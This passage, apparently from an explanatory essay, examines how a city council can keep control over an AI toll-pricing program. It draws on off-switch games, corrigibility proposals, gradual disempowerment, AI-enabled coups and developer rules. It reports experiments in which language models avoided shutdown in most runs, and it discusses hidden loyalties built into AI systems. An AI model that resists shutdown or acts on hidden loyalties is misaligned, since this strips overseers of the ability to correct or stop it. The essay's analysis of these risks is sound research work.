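
If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to approve whenever she has the new version, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Under the best arrangement, the assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though they share the same aims.

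The problem disappears if either the human or the assistant can tell the other everything it knows. But Garber and colleagues show that partial remedies can make the assistant defer less, whether they give the human more information or let the two exchange short messages. A council therefore couldn't assume that giving its toll officer an extra dashboard would make the optimiser more likely to wait for her.

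### Making deference unconditional

Another approach is to score deference separately instead of deriving it from the system's estimates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the system five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights make each safety score count for more than any possible gain on the task. In the pricing example, every plan is worth between −12 and 12, so two outcomes can differ by at most 24. If the safety scores favour waiting by 25 points, the optimiser waits, however high its confidence and however low it rates the council's judgment.

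Nayebi proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, so a system can accept every correction and still do harm. His guarantee of benefit requires a human who switches the system off whenever she expects it to do harm. A council officer who approves thousands of tolls without reading them doesn't meet that condition. Developers would also have to train the five scores the system uses from data, and the guarantee weakens as the errors in those scores grow.

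*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step the system either acts or asks, and it asks because of rewards it has learned, not built-in doubt about what people want. *The Veto Variable* describes a more optimistic version of this idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a system rewarded for deference during training tends to stay deferential.

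Elliott Thornley has a different proposal, which is to build a system with no preference between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. He proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, a system that prefers the outcomes of staying on will try to prevent its own shutdown, and one that prefers the outcomes of being off will try to cause it. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Cullen and colleagues have trained simple game-playing programs to behave as Thornley proposes.

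Thorstad thinks that making an agent indifferent to how long it runs makes it much less useful. Suppose a game ends after two moves unless the player presses a button that adds three more. The player can collect one coin in the short game and 1,000 in the long one. An indifferent player picks each length half the time, so it collects about 500 coins on average instead of the 1,000 it could have had. Many useful tasks, including most roadworks, require an agent to keep going long enough to finish them.

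Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the literature on it suggests. Thornley's theorem describes what a system prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, but the request is itself evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. A system that gives weight to people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad compares such a system to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

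Experiments with language models give this view some support. Thorstad describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers asked the models to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When they told the models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them exactly how to let the shutdown happen.

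These models date from 2025, and the worst possible outcome in the tests was an unfinished list of sums. The results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. That is less reassuring in an emergency, when officials may not have time to try four wordings of an instruction.

### Losing the skill to manage without it

In the off-switch game, the system's reason to defer depends partly on how often its overseers are wrong. Suppose the council's toll staff misjudge 10 percent of plans when the program arrives and 30 percent ten years later, because they no longer price roads themselves. Over the same period, the program's confidence in its plans rises to 90 percent. The program has a reason to defer to the staff at first, when their error rate is below the 12 percent limit in the table, but not after ten years.

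There is some evidence that people lose skills in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before it was introduced and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the doctors' workload had also risen, so the AI system may not explain the whole drop. Skills can also return. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly from fear of attacks on satellite navigation. But it still had the textbooks and people who knew the subject.

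The cost of switching back can deter a council from ending a program even if its staff keep their skills. Suppose rebuilding a toll office would cost $4 million, and the next election is three years away. Councillors who consider only the period before the election would accept a program that costs residents as much as $1.3 million a year more than the alternative. They would accept a larger extra cost if the bus budget had come to rely on toll revenue. A vendor with residual control over the software could raise its annual fee by nearly as much as the councillors would accept. A city that suspends its program for a year may also lose businesses to a neighbour that doesn't, which adds to the pressure to keep it.

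*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose the ability to take authority back without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems could do most of this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to do what people want, and people would have less leverage when they objected. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since rulers who don't depend on taxes can more easily ignore their citizens. The paper also argues that the losses would reinforce one another, because firms that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

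One objection is that voting and property rights don't lapse when people stop working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. People might also have AI advisers that warn them of the danger and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that Norway was already a democracy and still needed its people to work. No country has yet tested what happens when rulers need almost nobody, so their argument also has little direct evidence. It is more convincing as a reason to watch what governments still need people for than as a forecast.

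### Officials who can refuse

Rulers need officials to carry out their orders, and officials can refuse. In September 2013 allies of New Jersey's governor closed two of the three lanes leading from the town of Fort Lee onto the George Washington Bridge. The town's mayor had declined to endorse the governor. Bridge staff complied, and traffic jammed the town for four days. On the fifth morning the head of the agency that runs the bridge learned of the closure, wrote that he believed it broke the law, and reopened the lanes.

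In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse an unlawful order. The report identifies three dangers: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

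An unlawful order is more likely to be blocked when it needs many people to carry it out. If it needs 50 officials, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is about 8 percent. If one AI system does all 50 jobs and has the same 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance of compliance is 95 percent.

One objection is that officials are a poor safeguard. They often obey, as the bridge staff did, and their refusals aren't independent, since people look to one another before they take a risk. Officials can also obstruct lawful orders from an elected government they dislike. An AI system that refused 99 percent of unlawful orders would be a much better check than the 50 officials. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and want outsiders to audit them for hidden loyalties. But whoever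 can retrain the system can remove every refusal at once, whereas a leader has to replace officials one by one.

### What the next government inherits

A government can also exploit the rules it inherits. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) considers agencies that check each decision against fixed criteria to keep their use of AI lawful. These checks make open abuse easier to catch, but they also let a later government learn by trial and error what will pass. Suppose a new council leader wants to punish a suburb that votes against her. A direct surcharge would fail the check, but she can submit a "school safety zone", then a "heavy traffic corridor", and keep redrawing the boundary until the system passes one that covers the suburb.

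In Peterson's model, the chance that at least one harmful measure gets through and lasts is

1 − (1 − q)^(M × N),

where q is the chance that a single attempt passes, does damage and survives long enough to matter, M is the number of attempts at each procedure and N is the number of procedures. With q at 1 in 1,000 and ten attempts each, a government with 20 such procedures gives its successor an 18 percent chance. One with 200 procedures gives its successor an 86 percent chance. Limiting the successor to one attempt at each would bring that back to 18 percent.

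Stricter criteria therefore help at first, by exposing blatant violations. Peterson argues that beyond some point, making the criteria more uniform mainly helps insiders learn them. He suggests limiting how many versions of a measure officials can submit, separating those who review a measure from those who carry it out, and speeding up appeals so that bad measures don't last.

He also expects governments to only partly undo such systems. A crisis might push an agency to automate quickly, and a later government would want to keep the records while removing what makes the checks easy to exploit. Because that is expensive, it would probably stop before the risk fell back to its old level. A government that hands half its services to AI agents in two years, as the UAE plans to, could leave later governments a lot to undo.

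The model rests on assumptions and has no data to support it yet. It assumes that attempts are independent and that stricter rules don't shrink the grey area between lawful and unlawful quickly enough to offset the learning. Peterson accepts that if they did, the effect could disappear. Researchers could test his prediction that, after a change of government, contested measures that pass review will be more common where officials rely on widely shared AI checks.

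### What developers tell their systems

Two leading developers have written rules on these subjects. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. During the current period of AI development, it puts safety above Claude's other values, and safety here mainly means not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction or shutdown. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even if Claude is confident it knows better. This is closer to Nayebi's fixed priority than to the off-switch game, in which an AI defers less as it becomes more confident.

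The constitution also asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic writes that decisions to give AI systems high-stakes authority that people could not later revoke call for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid making them for now.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, bars the company's models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own, and says that humanity should stay in control of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. A model that works autonomously must stay within a scope its user has agreed to. Every scope must include a "shutdown timer", a condition under which the model stops until someone approves a new scope.

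Both companies let their models refuse but discourage them from reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. This is understandable, since a model can easily misread a situation, but it means the models provide only part of the check that a reluctant official does. An official who carries out an order can still tell a journalist about it. The companies' rules also describe how they try to train their models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. A government that found the rules inconvenient could build or modify a model without them.

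### The price of keeping control

Refusing to delegate also has drawbacks. Anthropic accepts in its constitution that if a model never resists oversight, it will sometimes be wrong not to. Earlier evidence showed that most of the American judges who overruled an algorithm on pre-trial release made worse decisions than it would have. If a program could prevent crashes by adjusting speed limits, a council that waited five years for more certainty could not undo the deaths that happened while it waited.

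To compare the costs, suppose the council must decide on the pricing plan for the next ten years. The plan is worth either 10 every year or −12 every year, with the same probabilities as before, and after one year everyone can see which.

| Arrangement | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Never delegate | 0 |
| Delegate with no way back | 10 × 1.2 = 12 |
| Delegate and cancel after a year if the plan is bad | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 12 = 55.2 |

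The right to cancel is worth 43.2 over the decade, so the council could spend 4 a year on spare staff and a shorter contract and still come out ahead. If the council were 99 percent sure of the plan, the right would be worth only about 1 over the same period, and refusing to delegate would forgo nearly 100. The case for keeping the right to cancel is therefore strongest for new systems, contested aims, and any system whose worst outcome is far worse than −12.

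### Expiry dates, reserved powers and spare staff

A sunset clause makes a delegation expire unless the council votes to renew it, so the program's supporters need a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to end it. But legislatures often renew such powers routinely. In 2001 the US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020 after several renewals, so an expiry date can work, but it can take a long time.

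A renewal vote also means little if the council has no other way to price its roads, because members will renew a bad program rather than accept gridlock. The vote should come early enough for the council to find a replacement, and by then the council should have the evidence it needs, including results on any aims the program's score leaves out.

Reserved powers let the council step in before the expiry date. Britain's Bank of England Act 1998 gives the central bank control of interest rates but lets the Treasury take over in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury's order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. The council could similarly keep a right to suspend the program at once, provided it publicly explained why and voted within a month. These conditions would limit the risk of councillors overriding the program to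 favour a friend or win an election.

To use such a right, the council needs the passwords, the data, a licence to run the software without the vendor, and a simple toll timetable that it keeps up to date. It also needs people who know how to set tolls without the program. The council could keep a few toll staff and have them set the tolls by hand on one unannounced day each quarter. Drivers would lose a little time on those days. If the staff couldn't cope, the council would find out in time to train them before it had to vote on renewal.
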